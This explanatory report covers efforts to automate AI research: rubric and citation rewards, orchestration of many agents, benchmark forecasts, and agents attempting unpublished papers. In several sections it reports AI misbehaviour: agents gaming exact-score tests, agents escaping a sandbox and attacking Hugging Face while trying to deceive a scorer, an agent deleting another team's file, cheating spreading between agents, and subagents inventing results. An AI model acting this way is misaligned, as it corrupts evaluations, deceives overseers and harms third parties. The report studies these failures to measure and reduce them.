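The last trick works because every answer affects the exact score. On a test with 1,000 questions, changing one answer raises the accuracy by 0.1 percentage points if the new answer is right and lowers it by the same amount if it is wrong. The agents used this on the five examples they were least sure about.

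None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones when the researchers tried to block them. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten for hundreds of hours of work. Harder test questions of the same kind didn't expose the shortcuts, because the shortcuts worked on those too. Wen and colleagues conclude that people should test agents' methods on entirely new datasets, and that the bottleneck is moving from having ideas to designing good evaluations.

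### Grading against a rubric

Faraday is a research agent that learned from another model's rubric grades. In *Import AI 469*, Clark describes it as an early sign of research taste, or roughly research judgment, in AI.

Falck and colleagues built Faraday at the startup Inherent. They took 100 papers on machine learning and AI for science and removed one results figure at a time, which gave them 242 training tasks and 68 test tasks. The agent must run experiments to reproduce the missing figure. It gets 60 minutes and a seventh of an H200 chip, so it often has to design a smaller experiment that still tests the paper's claim.

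Faraday is a model with 27 billion parameters that directs a much larger one, GPT-5.5, which writes the code. For each task, Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric without seeing the missing figure. Another copy of GPT-5.5 then judges Faraday's work, spending up to 10 minutes inspecting it, with the option to rerun the code. It compares the result with the original figure and gives a score from 0 to 1 for each of five criteria: the figure's appearance, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness to the method, use of the computing budget and scientific integrity. The reward is the average of the five scores.

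The researchers ran the judge on each attempt three times to reduce random variation. The judge also estimated how much each of Faraday's steps had contributed to the result, so that training could give more weight to the important ones. Because Faraday could not see the rubric, it could less easily tailor its writing to the judge.

Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each working alone, on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, which it had practiced on, and on 60% of the test tasks, which came from papers in other sciences. Its average test score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Rewriting GPT-5.5's instructions 24 times in response to the judge's feedback barely narrowed the gap. Faraday was trained in a loop, and its gains carried over to new papers without any reward during the test.

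However, the same judge produced both the training reward and the test scores, so Faraday may partly have learned what the judge scores highly. To check how well the judge agrees with experts, the researchers asked people who had or were pursuing PhDs to rank attempts. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$.

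| Rankings compared | Kendall's $\tau$ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the rubric judge | 0.66 | 83% |
| Two human experts | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and a human expert | 0.19 | 60% |
| Judge without a rubric and a human expert | 0.15 | 58% |

The researchers chose the tasks on which the AI judge and the human experts disagreed most, so agreement on ordinary tasks is probably higher. But the AI judge's verdicts matched each other across runs much more often than they matched the experts' verdicts. Running the judge three times reduces random errors but not any consistent bias, which a model can learn to exploit over thousands of training attempts. The experts also disagreed with one another, so even a judge that perfectly imitated one expert would not reliably predict what the others thought.

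In a second, somewhat reassuring study, experts looked at 41 of Faraday's attempts that the judge had rated much higher than those of its two rivals, and preferred 29 of them to both rivals' attempts. If the experts had chosen at random among the three, they would have picked Faraday's about 14 times. This doesn't show that experts prefer Faraday's work on average, because the researchers selected attempts that the judge had already rated highly.

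Replication is also easier to grade than original research because the judge has the published result. When Falck and colleagues wrote 20 variations on the papers with new data or claims, the judge preferred Faraday to GPT-5.5 on 19 of them, but they had not compared the judge with experts on such tasks. So far, rubric training seems to help a model carry out an underspecified experiment, but there is less evidence that it helps it choose a worthwhile one.

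Clark also describes DiG-bench, which scores exploration without a rubric. It consists of 70 text games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The game program contains the goal, so it can score the result exactly. People have beaten every game, but the best models, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, scored only about 20% on the hardest tier. Clark expects models to match people by mid-2027. Games like these could let models practice forming and testing hypotheses at low cost, but their designers gave each one rules that can be discovered, which isn't guaranteed in open-ended research.

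### Predicting which research will succeed

If a model could predict the value of an idea, developers would not have to wait months for the reward. The simplest such model learns from past experiments. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) paired research ideas that had the same goal and recorded which one worked better on benchmarks. It reports that a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 such pairs, and given a tool for finding related papers, picked the better idea 63.6% of the time on unpublished projects. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models can also learn to make these predictions, and that reinforcement learning made them about 3% more accurate than training them directly on the answers.

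An accuracy of 63.6% is well below certainty but still useful for search. Suppose that the true quality of ideas and the model's estimates of it both follow bell curves. If the model ranks a random pair correctly with probability $a$, the correlation between estimate and quality is

$$\rho = \sin\left(\pi\left(a-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

For $a = 0.636$, $\rho$ is about 0.41. A team that tests the idea the predictor ranks highest out of ten would get about 41% of the improvement over choosing at random that a perfect predictor would bring. Using the same predictor in training would be riskier, because the model would learn to write ideas that score well, and these could differ more and more from the ideas used to check the predictor.

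Citations provide far more examples. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. They trained models to pick the more-cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. The trained model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which is after the period covered by the training data.

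Tong and colleagues then used the trained judge to compute rewards for another model, which proposes follow-up ideas to a given paper. The model writes a group of ideas, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In a group of eight, an idea that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of $5/7$, or about 0.71. The trained model's ideas beat the original model's in comparisons by AI judges. Neither set of ideas was tested through the years of research needed to show whether they would produce useful results.

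Citation counts are very easy to collect, but they take a long time to accumulate and partly measure popularity. Abstracts also usually describe what a finished project found, while a researcher choosing a project has only a plan. *TastyBench*, another test based on citations, found leading models quite bad at predicting how quickly papers gather citations, and suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of taste.

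Expert judgments of proposals come closer to the decision a researcher faces. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked safety researchers to score proposals for AI safety research, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt confident and saw a clear difference. The best model, Fable 5, chose the proposal the researchers preferred 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher. Random guessing would score 50%, and almost none of the models' scores clearly differed from that.

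The margin of error on these scores is about 10 points, and Fable 5 reached 69% when the two proposals addressed different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people. But human agreement was only 53% before discussion, so making a reliable reward from expert opinion takes a lot of expert time. Such a reward would also only teach a model to agree with experts, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better.

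Some tests measure a narrower skill that may be easier to reward. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,099 research proposals to test whether models can recognize unsound methods before anyone spends money on an experiment. A model that can do this could prevent waste without predicting which sound ideas will matter.

### Raileanu's argument about the missing reward

Roberta Raileanu, who leads the open-endedness team at Google DeepMind, argues that there is still no training reward for novelty, useful dead ends or taste. Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026) describes a talk in which Raileanu contrasted science with the board game Go. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move no human expert would have chosen. AlphaGo could discover such moves because winning gave it a clear reward, whereas part of the work in open research is deciding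 what should count as winning.

Raileanu's main example is the personal computer, which an engineer in the 1800s could not have built by making better and better abacuses. Computers needed inventions such as the vacuum tube, which engineers developed to amplify radio signals. A reward for better calculation would have given them no reason to work on it. In the same way, improving a benchmark score step by step can miss an idea that lowers the score today but becomes valuable when combined with a later discovery.

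Raileanu suggests keeping many different solutions and rewarding them for being novel, diverse and interesting as well as for performing well. A language model can judge what people would find interesting, but Raileanu regards this as a stopgap. "The key is, do you have the right signal?" Raileanu said. AI judges agreed only weakly with experts in the experiments on Faraday and TASTE, which supports this concern.

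Wen and colleagues question whether AI research needs taste as much as this argument implies. In their experiment, some elegant ideas might do worse than simple ones, and agents succeeded in several directions the researchers had expected to fail. If experiments are cheap and only final performance matters, trying many ideas may reduce the need for skill in choosing among them. This reply works best for small experiments, since even a large company can run only a few very large ones.

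Dead ends are harder to reward. A developer could trace which failed projects contributed to a later success and reward those. But by then the developer would probably have replaced the model that did the original work, and a project's contribution is often hard to separate from everything else that happened. The records could still help to train later models, though each major discovery would provide few examples.

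Raileanu's team is also trying to make research skill trainable. Its framework DiscoBench can generate more than 400 million AI research tasks by combining different problems and parts of a training system. In early results, agents that practiced on a larger and more varied set of tasks did better on tasks they hadn't seen. But all of these tasks have a measurable result, so training on them could make agents better at working on a question without teaching them which questions to ask.

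### How cheating corrupts the reward

Reward hacking can go well beyond copying an answer. An agent might alter the scoring program, or do what the test measures while damaging something else. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for ways to deceive the test's scorer.

Rates of cheating vary widely between models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8% of runs, and Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest of all. In one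 scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using.

The estimates are uncertain (the 95% interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences between models mean little. But the difference between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance, which suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating.

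Even rare cheating can dominate the rewards on a hard task. Suppose a model cheats in a fraction $c$ of its attempts and always gets away with it, and its honest attempts succeed with probability $p$. The share of successful attempts that are cheats is

$$\frac{c}{c+(1-c)p}$$

The table applies Gray Swan's rates to an easy task and a hard one, on the assumption that the rates would be the same on both.

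| Attempts with cheating | Cheats among successes when $p$ = 50% | Cheats among successes when $p$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 2% | 45% |
| 4.1% | 8% | 81% |
| 62.8% | 77% | 99% |

On the hard task, a model that cheats in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts would still get almost half its rewards from cheating. Training would strengthen the cheating along with the honest work. Honest success is rare on many open-ended research tasks, so open-ended research needs much better protection against cheating than routine programming does. Learning to cheat can also affect a model's behavior beyond the task. Faisal reports an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to behave badly in more serious ways.

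A search loop can spread cheating without any training, because agents copy one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Among those that saw an AI reviewer reject the cheat, 34% still cheated. Agents that share a record of ideas, as the weak-to-strong agents did, can therefore pick up bad methods as well as good ones.

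Developers can't remove cheats from a training set unless they can find them, and both people and AI judges miss some. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) contains programming tasks with planted loopholes and automatically records when an agent uses one. This gives a reliable count for the planted loopholes, but in the weak-to-strong experiment, the agents found loopholes the researchers didn't know about.

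## How much of the gain comes from many agents working together

Running several agents together can raise scores on research tasks, but usually by less than switching to a better model. In *AReaL-RSI*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had agents speed up programs for graphics chips. Replacing a single agent with a coordinated team raised the average speedup from 1.74-fold to 2.30-fold. Giving the single agent a stronger model instead raised it to 6.28-fold. Teams help most when a program can score every attempt, because more attempts are useful only if the good ones can be found.

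### Four ways to combine agents

The simplest way to orchestrate agents is to have several attempt the same task independently and keep the best result. This requires some way to pick the best result, such as a test program, a person or another model.

A lead agent can instead divide the task, create subagents to work on the parts, and combine their results. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as lead agents on 400 tasks, such as finding the cause of a software failure or writing a survey of several papers. The lead agent was not allowed to do the work itself, so its score depended largely on how well it organized the others. Models were better at handing out work than at combining the results. Spending more did not reliably raise scores, and the models that ran the most subagents at once did not save the most time.

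Agents can also share findings while working on the same problem, as they did in Wen and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiment. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent controls a robot and copies successful training methods from the others through Git, a system for sharing versions of code. With more agents and robots, the group found a good method much sooner. Finishing sooner can still cost more, because eight robots that finish in a quarter of the time use twice as many robot-hours as one.

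Finally, developers can train a model to direct other models. The Chinese company Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train its model Kimi K2.5 to coordinate up to 100 subagents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the reward as

$$r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}$$

Here $r_{\text{perf}}$ depends on the quality of the result, and the other two terms reward the model for running subagents in parallel and for getting their work finished. Moonshot reduced $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ during training, so the model gained less and less from starting subagents that didn't improve the result.

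### One research run, step by step

Shen, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research*, describe a small research team in enough detail to follow. Three worker agents and a coordinator try to improve a program that trains a small language model. Each round has six steps:

1. Each worker receives its own copy of the best program so far, and a shared log of what has worked and what has failed.
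2. Each worker proposes a change to the code and gives a reason for it.
3. An automatic check rejects changes that would obviously crash.
4. The remaining programs each train a model for five minutes, one after another on the same chip. A program stays in contention if its model predicts text better than the previous best.
5. If more than one program improves on the previous best, the coordinator merges the changes and tests the merged program. It must beat the best individual program to be accepted.
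6. The winner becomes the starting point for the next round, and the log records the results.

A team of agents found seven improvements to the program in 50 rounds. A single agent improved it at first but soon stopped making progress. The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of teamwork, though, because the team could run up to four training jobs per round and the single agent only one, which is up to 1,000 minutes of training against 250 over the 50 rounds. The team's coordinator also ran on a different model from the workers.

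The workers' ideas were not very varied. They spent many rounds narrowing the same layers of the language model, from 4 times the model's main width to 0.75 times. Shen and colleagues also tried a team of three specialists who edited one program in turn before each training job. The team found only three improvements in 50 rounds, and its programs crashed more often, but it changed several parts of the program at once.

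### Twenty attempts and a checker

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 10% of the time. The chance that 20 independent attempts all fail is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%. But if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded, choosing one at random still gives a 10% chance of success.

Most real checkers are somewhere between perfect and useless. Suppose a checker accepts every correct result and a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones, and the team picks at random from the accepted results. If each of $n$ attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that the team ends up with a correct result is

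$$\frac{p}{q}\left(1-(1-q)^n\right), \qquad q = p+(1-p)f$$

where $q$ is the chance that the checker accepts an attempt. The table uses a $p$ of 10%.

| Share of wrong results accepted | Success with 20 attempts | Success with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 83% | 92% |
| 10% | 52% | 53% |
| 50% | 18% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

If the checker accepts one in ten wrong results, going from 20 attempts to 100 adds only about one percentage point. Improving the checker so that it accepts only one in a hundred adds about 31 points with no extra attempts. Using many agents together therefore helps most where results can already be checked well, as with formal proofs and programs scored on speed. It helps much less with choosing between research proposals, where AI judges do little better than chance.

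The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If a model always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the others, 20 attempts at each will leave its score at 10%. Using different models can help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Ann, Liu and Tan (2026), in *The Interaction Tax*, gave teams of agents 11 optimization problems with exact scores. Every team built from copies of one model scored zero on at least one problem, while a team that mixed Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini never did. In a follow-up on three problems, mixing models raised scores by 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, but by only 0.01 with one problem excluded.

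### Recursive's results

The company Recursive runs many lines of research at once, combines the promising ones and checks the results for reward hacking and luck. Its *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (June 2026) reports new best results on three benchmarks.

| Task | Previous best | Recursive's result | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the best small language model in five minutes | 0.9372 bits per byte | 0.9109 bits per byte | 1.3 times faster to the same quality |
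| NanoGPT speedrun | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds | 3% less time |
| Speed up 235 programs for graphics chips | 0.699 | 0.754 | 18% of the remaining gap closed |

Bits per byte measures prediction error, so lower is better. The previous best result on this task came from a public project in which dozens of people and hundreds of their agents had worked together. On the chip programs, a score of 1 is the estimated best performance the hardware allows. The gap to that limit fell 18%, from 0.301 to 0.246.

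The speedrun gain is small, but at METR's estimate of $2,500 in human labor per 1% speedup, it would be worth about $7,000.

Recursive chose these tasks partly because they have clear scores that vary little between runs, so its system could check its work reliably. Its best language-model program combined many changes, the kind of progress that merging several lines of work should produce. But Recursive compared its whole system with earlier records. To find out how much the orchestration contributed, it would have to give a single agent the same model and the same amount of computing.

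### One agent against several at equal cost

When researchers give a single agent and a team equal compute, the single agent often wins. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with several kinds of team on questions that required combining several facts, giving the agent and each team the same number of tokens for thinking. The single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning.

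Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything a single agent can see, and $M$ the messages that agents in a team pass on after reading $C$. Then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarizes. A team can still win if the material is so long or confusing that a single agent uses it badly. The argument also applies only to a fixed body of material. Research agents run experiments, and a team that runs different experiments collects information that no member had at the start.

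*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, using the same tools and computing budget. Teams ranged from 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, to 70% worse on a planning game in which each step depends on earlier ones. Using a team tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is rough because the study's statistical model explains little more than a third of the variation in results.

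Kim and colleagues also found that errors multiplied about 17-fold when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results, but only about fourfold when a central agent did. Ann and colleagues found that working separately was the best way to run a mixed team, but they had a program to score every solution. When their agents read one another's complete solutions, they converged on similar answers within one round, and mixed teams lost the benefit of their variety. Even so, no team design beat the best single-agent method on average.

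Discussion can also replace correct answers with wrong ones. Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, ran six team designs and a single agent on 3,302 tasks, all using GPT-4.1. They recorded token use but didn't equalize it. Five of the six teams did worse than the single agent, including one that used more than four times as many tokens. The sixth team scored 79.7%, compared with 76.7% for the single agent, and used 27% more tokens. In one run on school mathematics problems, discussion turned 36 correct first answers into wrong ones and only 6 wrong answers into correct ones.

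Most of these experiments used models that are now old, on questions that take much less work than a research project. Newer models can solve more tasks alone, which should reduce the benefit of teams on those tasks. Teams have more room to help on research problems that even the best models rarely solve.

### Separating the model, the scaffold and the budget

To find out what produced a gain, researchers need to change one thing at a time. Zhou and colleagues did part of this by testing two models, each as a single agent and as a team of agents. The table shows the average speedup on seven chip programs.

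| Model | One agent | Coordinated team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.74 | 2.30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.28 | 8.59 |

Using a team multiplied the speedup by 1.32 with the weaker model and by 1.37 with the stronger one. Switching to the stronger model multiplied it by 3.6 for the single agent and by 3.7 for the team. But each team member had an hour, while the single agent had only one hour, so some of the team's advantage may come from the extra time. Testing a single agent with as many hours as the whole team would show how much.

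A second comparison is fairer because it used four agents in every case. On seven combinations of model and program, agents that shared findings and had different specialties wrote programs that ran in 2–28% less time than those by independent agents. Sharing without specialties made Luna's programs slower in two of the three cases where it succeeded. Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the runs, so the smaller differences could be luck.

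The scaffold can also favor one model over another, as it did on CORE-Bench. Clark's *Import AI 482* describes a benchmark for improving programs on Huawei chips. Claude Code produced the best scores overall, but GPT models did well in OpenAI's Codex. Running every model in the same scaffold could therefore understate what some of them can do.

Clark also describes an experiment that varies only the budget. (It is called FrontierML, like the benchmark from Synthetic Sciences, but has 21 different tasks.) Agents could spend $10, $50 or $200 per task on computing and data to train a model. The table gives the average increase in score, in points.

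| Researcher | Gain with $10 | Gain with $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Human researcher | 56.0 | 66.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.4 | 58.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 25.5 | 29.6 |

A budget twenty times larger added 13 points for Opus 5.5 and 4 for Kimi. Opus with $10 did much better than Kimi with $200, so the choice of model mattered more than the budget on these tasks.

Systems with the same final score can differ in efficiency. To measure this, Yang and Cao (2026), in *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research*, suggest averaging the best score so far over the budget. If two systems each have 500 experiments, and one rises from 0.4 to 0.8 after 100 experiments and the other after 400, their averages are 0.72 and 0.48. Yang and Cao tested four search strategies with the same model and budget on 12 programming tasks, and none was the most efficient on every task. A method that kept moving experiments to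 the lines of work that were improving did almost as well as choosing the best strategy for each task in advance.

Three problems often make orchestration look better than it is:

- **Unequal spending.** Counting rounds or hours hides the cost of running agents in parallel. A fair comparison adds up all the model use and computing, including the coordinator's.
- **Reporting only the best run.** If a team of 20 submits its best result, the single agent should get 20 attempts too, with the same selector.
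- **Leaving out human steering.** People may choose the starting directions (as in the weak-to-strong experiment), write the agents' roles or decide which runs to continue. Reports should list these decisions, and ideally include a run without them.

### How far orchestration can go without a better model

If a model succeeds on 10% of its attempts and a perfect checker identifies the successes, 10 attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, 20 give 88% and 30 give 96%. On a task where the model succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts, reaching 88% takes about 2,100 attempts. If the model can never succeed, extra attempts don't help. Agents working as a team can build on each other's partial progress, which independent attempts can't do, but only if some agent can take the next step.

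In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a system tested research ideas by running them. As the search went on, only Claude Opus 4.5 clearly kept finding better ideas, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 soon stopped improving. A better model therefore raises the starting score and can also keep finding better ideas for longer.

The NanoGPT speedrun suggests the same. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 carried out about 10,000 experiments in two weeks, using 14,000 H200 chip-hours. They cut training steps to 2,930, beating the human record at the time by 60. Claude Fable 5 later reached 2,726, according to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. Fable 5's best run took about 1,700 chip-hours. The comparison is rough because the set-ups differed and the 1,700 chip-hours exclude Fable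 5's other runs.

Better organization can still bring some progress with the same models. Gao and colleagues improved lead agents by giving them written lessons from earlier runs. Zhou and colleagues built teams that revise their written methods after each project, but have not measured whether this helps on later ones.

Training a model to direct others has so far brought small gains over the best single model available. Fugu, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, is a language model trained to assign work to other companies' models. In one comparison in the company's *Sakana Fugu*, it scored 95.1% on GPQA and 54.2% on a set of software tasks, while the best single models scored 94.4% and 53.4%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs* (2026) notes that Fugu still depends on the models it can call.

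### When agents' work becomes training data

Running many agents together could have a more lasting effect if developers train new models on what the agents produce. Suppose agents attempt many tasks, a reliable checker identifies the correct solutions, and training on those solutions raises a model's success rate from 10% to 20% per attempt. The new model needs about 10 attempts, instead of 20, for an 88% chance of solving a task. The developer could use the compute this frees for harder tasks and repeat the process.

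For part of Fugu's training, according to *Fugu blends models task by task*, Sakana had each model in the pool attempt the same tasks several times, scored the results automatically and trained Fugu to predict which models would succeed. This taught Fugu to choose among the models, but it didn't improve the models themselves.

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* describes training a small model, Qwen3-30B, with the results of its research ideas as the reward. The average quality of its ideas rose, but the best idea got no better. The model settled on a few ideas that were easy to carry out, and its proposals became less varied. A search keeps only the best idea, so this training did not make the model more useful for discovery.

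## Whether gains on scored tasks carry over to research without a score

AI models are getting better at research that no program can score, but they still do much worse at it than their results on scored tasks would suggest. In a 2026 study, agents spent six days on the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, and the papers' authors rejected both attempts. Other tests of judgment show some improvement within a year. So far the gap looks more like a delay than a permanent limit, though the evidence comes from only a few tasks.

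### A forecast built from benchmarks and gaps

In early 2025, a forecaster proposed a way to use benchmark scores to predict when AI research would be automated. The milestone was AI that would make algorithmic progress five times as fast as it would be without any models released after 2024. The forecaster thought this AI would have to do almost all research engineering, which means building and monitoring experiments, and choose experiments about as well as the median researcher at a leading AI company.

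The forecast has three steps:

1. Extend the trend on RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research-engineering environments, until models saturate it. The forecaster gave this about a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2025.
2. List the gaps between RE-Bench and real research. Real projects take longer, give worse feedback and involve more code, and the AI would also have to be much cheaper or faster than people.
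3. Estimate how long each gap would take to close at the pace of 2024, then adjust for growth in computing power and for any help AI is already giving to research.

The forecaster thought models could plausibly close the gaps by the end of 2028, but was very unsure how long each one would take.

The date also depends on whether developers can work on all the gaps at once. If $T_{\text{sat}}$ is the date of saturation and gap $i$ takes a time $g_i$ to close, the target date is

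$$T_{\text{sat}} + \sum_i g_i \quad \text{(one after another)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad T_{\text{sat}} + \max_i g_i \quad \text{(all at once)}$$

Suppose models saturate RE-Bench at the end of 2025 and the four gaps take 18, 12, 6 and 6 months to close. The target date is mid-2029 if developers close the gaps one after another, and mid-2027 if they work on all four in parallel. Either date could be too early if the list is missing a gap.

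### Why the gaps might close more slowly than the benchmarks

A critic replied that developers train for whatever they can measure, so the gaps are in skills they can't measure. Recent progress on benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to how fast those gaps will close. Training on a benchmark improves its score more than it improves related skills, and developers make faster progress when they get quick, precise feedback.

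The critic's example was GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4 did only slightly better than random guessing, and 18 months later the best models beat experts with PhDs. Someone who saw only those scores would greatly overestimate how much more useful the models had become as research assistants. GPT-4 already knew a lot of science, but it couldn't look at a messy situation and work out what mattered, and the critic thought newer models still couldn't. The critic used a model that was better than they were at programming contests but could not have done their job for an hour without help.

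If the gaps close at half the expected speed, the 42 months in the example become 84, and the target date moves from mid-2029 to the end of 2032.

Measured progress has so far followed the pattern the critic would expect. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had accelerated on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, where models work without outside tools, a set-up that developers have not focused on in recent training. But the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration.

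The critic's argument is weaker if developers find ways to measure the missing skills. The critic expected developers to start trying seriously in 2027 or 2028, but by 2026 they were already training models on rubric grades and citation counts. If a measure captures a missing skill, models may improve at that skill as fast as they improve on benchmarks. Another participant in the debate thought a company could sensibly leave judgment until later, because automating engineering first would speed up all its later work, including its work on judgment.

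Another objection was that the list left out the ability to invent new concepts, such as belief propagation, a method of calculating probabilities that the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1982. A computer from the 1960s could have run it, so more computing power and faster programming would probably not have produced it any sooner. However, Robert Gallager had already published essentially the same method in 1962 for correcting errors in transmitted data, and nobody noticed the connection for decades. An AI system that searched the whole literature for help with each new problem might have found the connection much earlier. Some conceptual advances may need less invention than they seem to.

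### Agents attempt the questions of two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested open-ended research directly with what they call shadow evaluations. An agent receives the central question of a research paper that is not yet public, and the people who wrote the paper review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training. The reviewers have spent months on the same question, so they can judge whether the agent made progress.

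The researchers chose two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The Personas paper asks how language models' personas work and how well people can control them. The TabPFN paper looks for a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data.

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had $3,000 for model use, credits for graphics chips, a virtual machine and web access. The researchers set a five-day deadline and later added a sixth day. The agents could delegate work to subagents and get feedback on drafts from three outside AI reviewing tools and from a subagent that saw only the finished paper.

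The table gives the scores from the original authors, as Kirgis and colleagues report them.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did all the engineering without help, apart from one bug in the scaffold. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and produced complete papers. Before the results were in, 9 of the 11 study collaborators who answered a question about failures had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. The Personas agent made one minor discovery that might be interesting. Training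 a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly.

### What went wrong in the agents' research

The agents gave up on good ideas too early. The Personas agent set aside 42 hours for exploration and planned to compare three methods. The first method gave some positive results, so it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, using small experiments and artificial data. It then argued that the detector it was looking for could not exist and wrote a paper about this negative result. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents tried their most ambitious ideas first, so rejecting ideas hastily left them with the weakest ones.

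Criticism didn't help much either. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the experts later found, and the agents' own reviewing subagent never accepted a draft in 15 rounds. But the reviews mixed serious faults with many trivial ones, and the agents gave them about equal weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims without changing the research. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, noticed that each time the agent gave up a hypothesis, it moved to a narrower and duller one. Neither agent started over, although each could have given the question to a new subagent with no record of the failed attempts.

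They also managed resources and followed instructions poorly. Both spent less than half of their budget for model use, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Both exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive claims when their experiments contradicted them, and the lead agents caught all five cases in which subagents invented or misrepresented results. The projects failed because the agents chose the wrong experiments, so better protection against cheating would not have saved them.

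Developers could still use AI reviewers' verdicts as a training reward if the reviewers can recognize good research better than agents can produce it. But both papers deserved to fail, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Giving the same reviewers a mixture of strong and weak human papers would show whether they can tell them apart.

### How much two rejected papers can show

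Two failures say little about how often agents would succeed. If an agent fails at all of $n$ tasks, the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% level, is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

This is 78% for two tasks and 14% for twenty. The logs are better evidence than the two verdicts because the same mistakes appeared in all five of the study's runs, which included two pilots and a repeat with another model.

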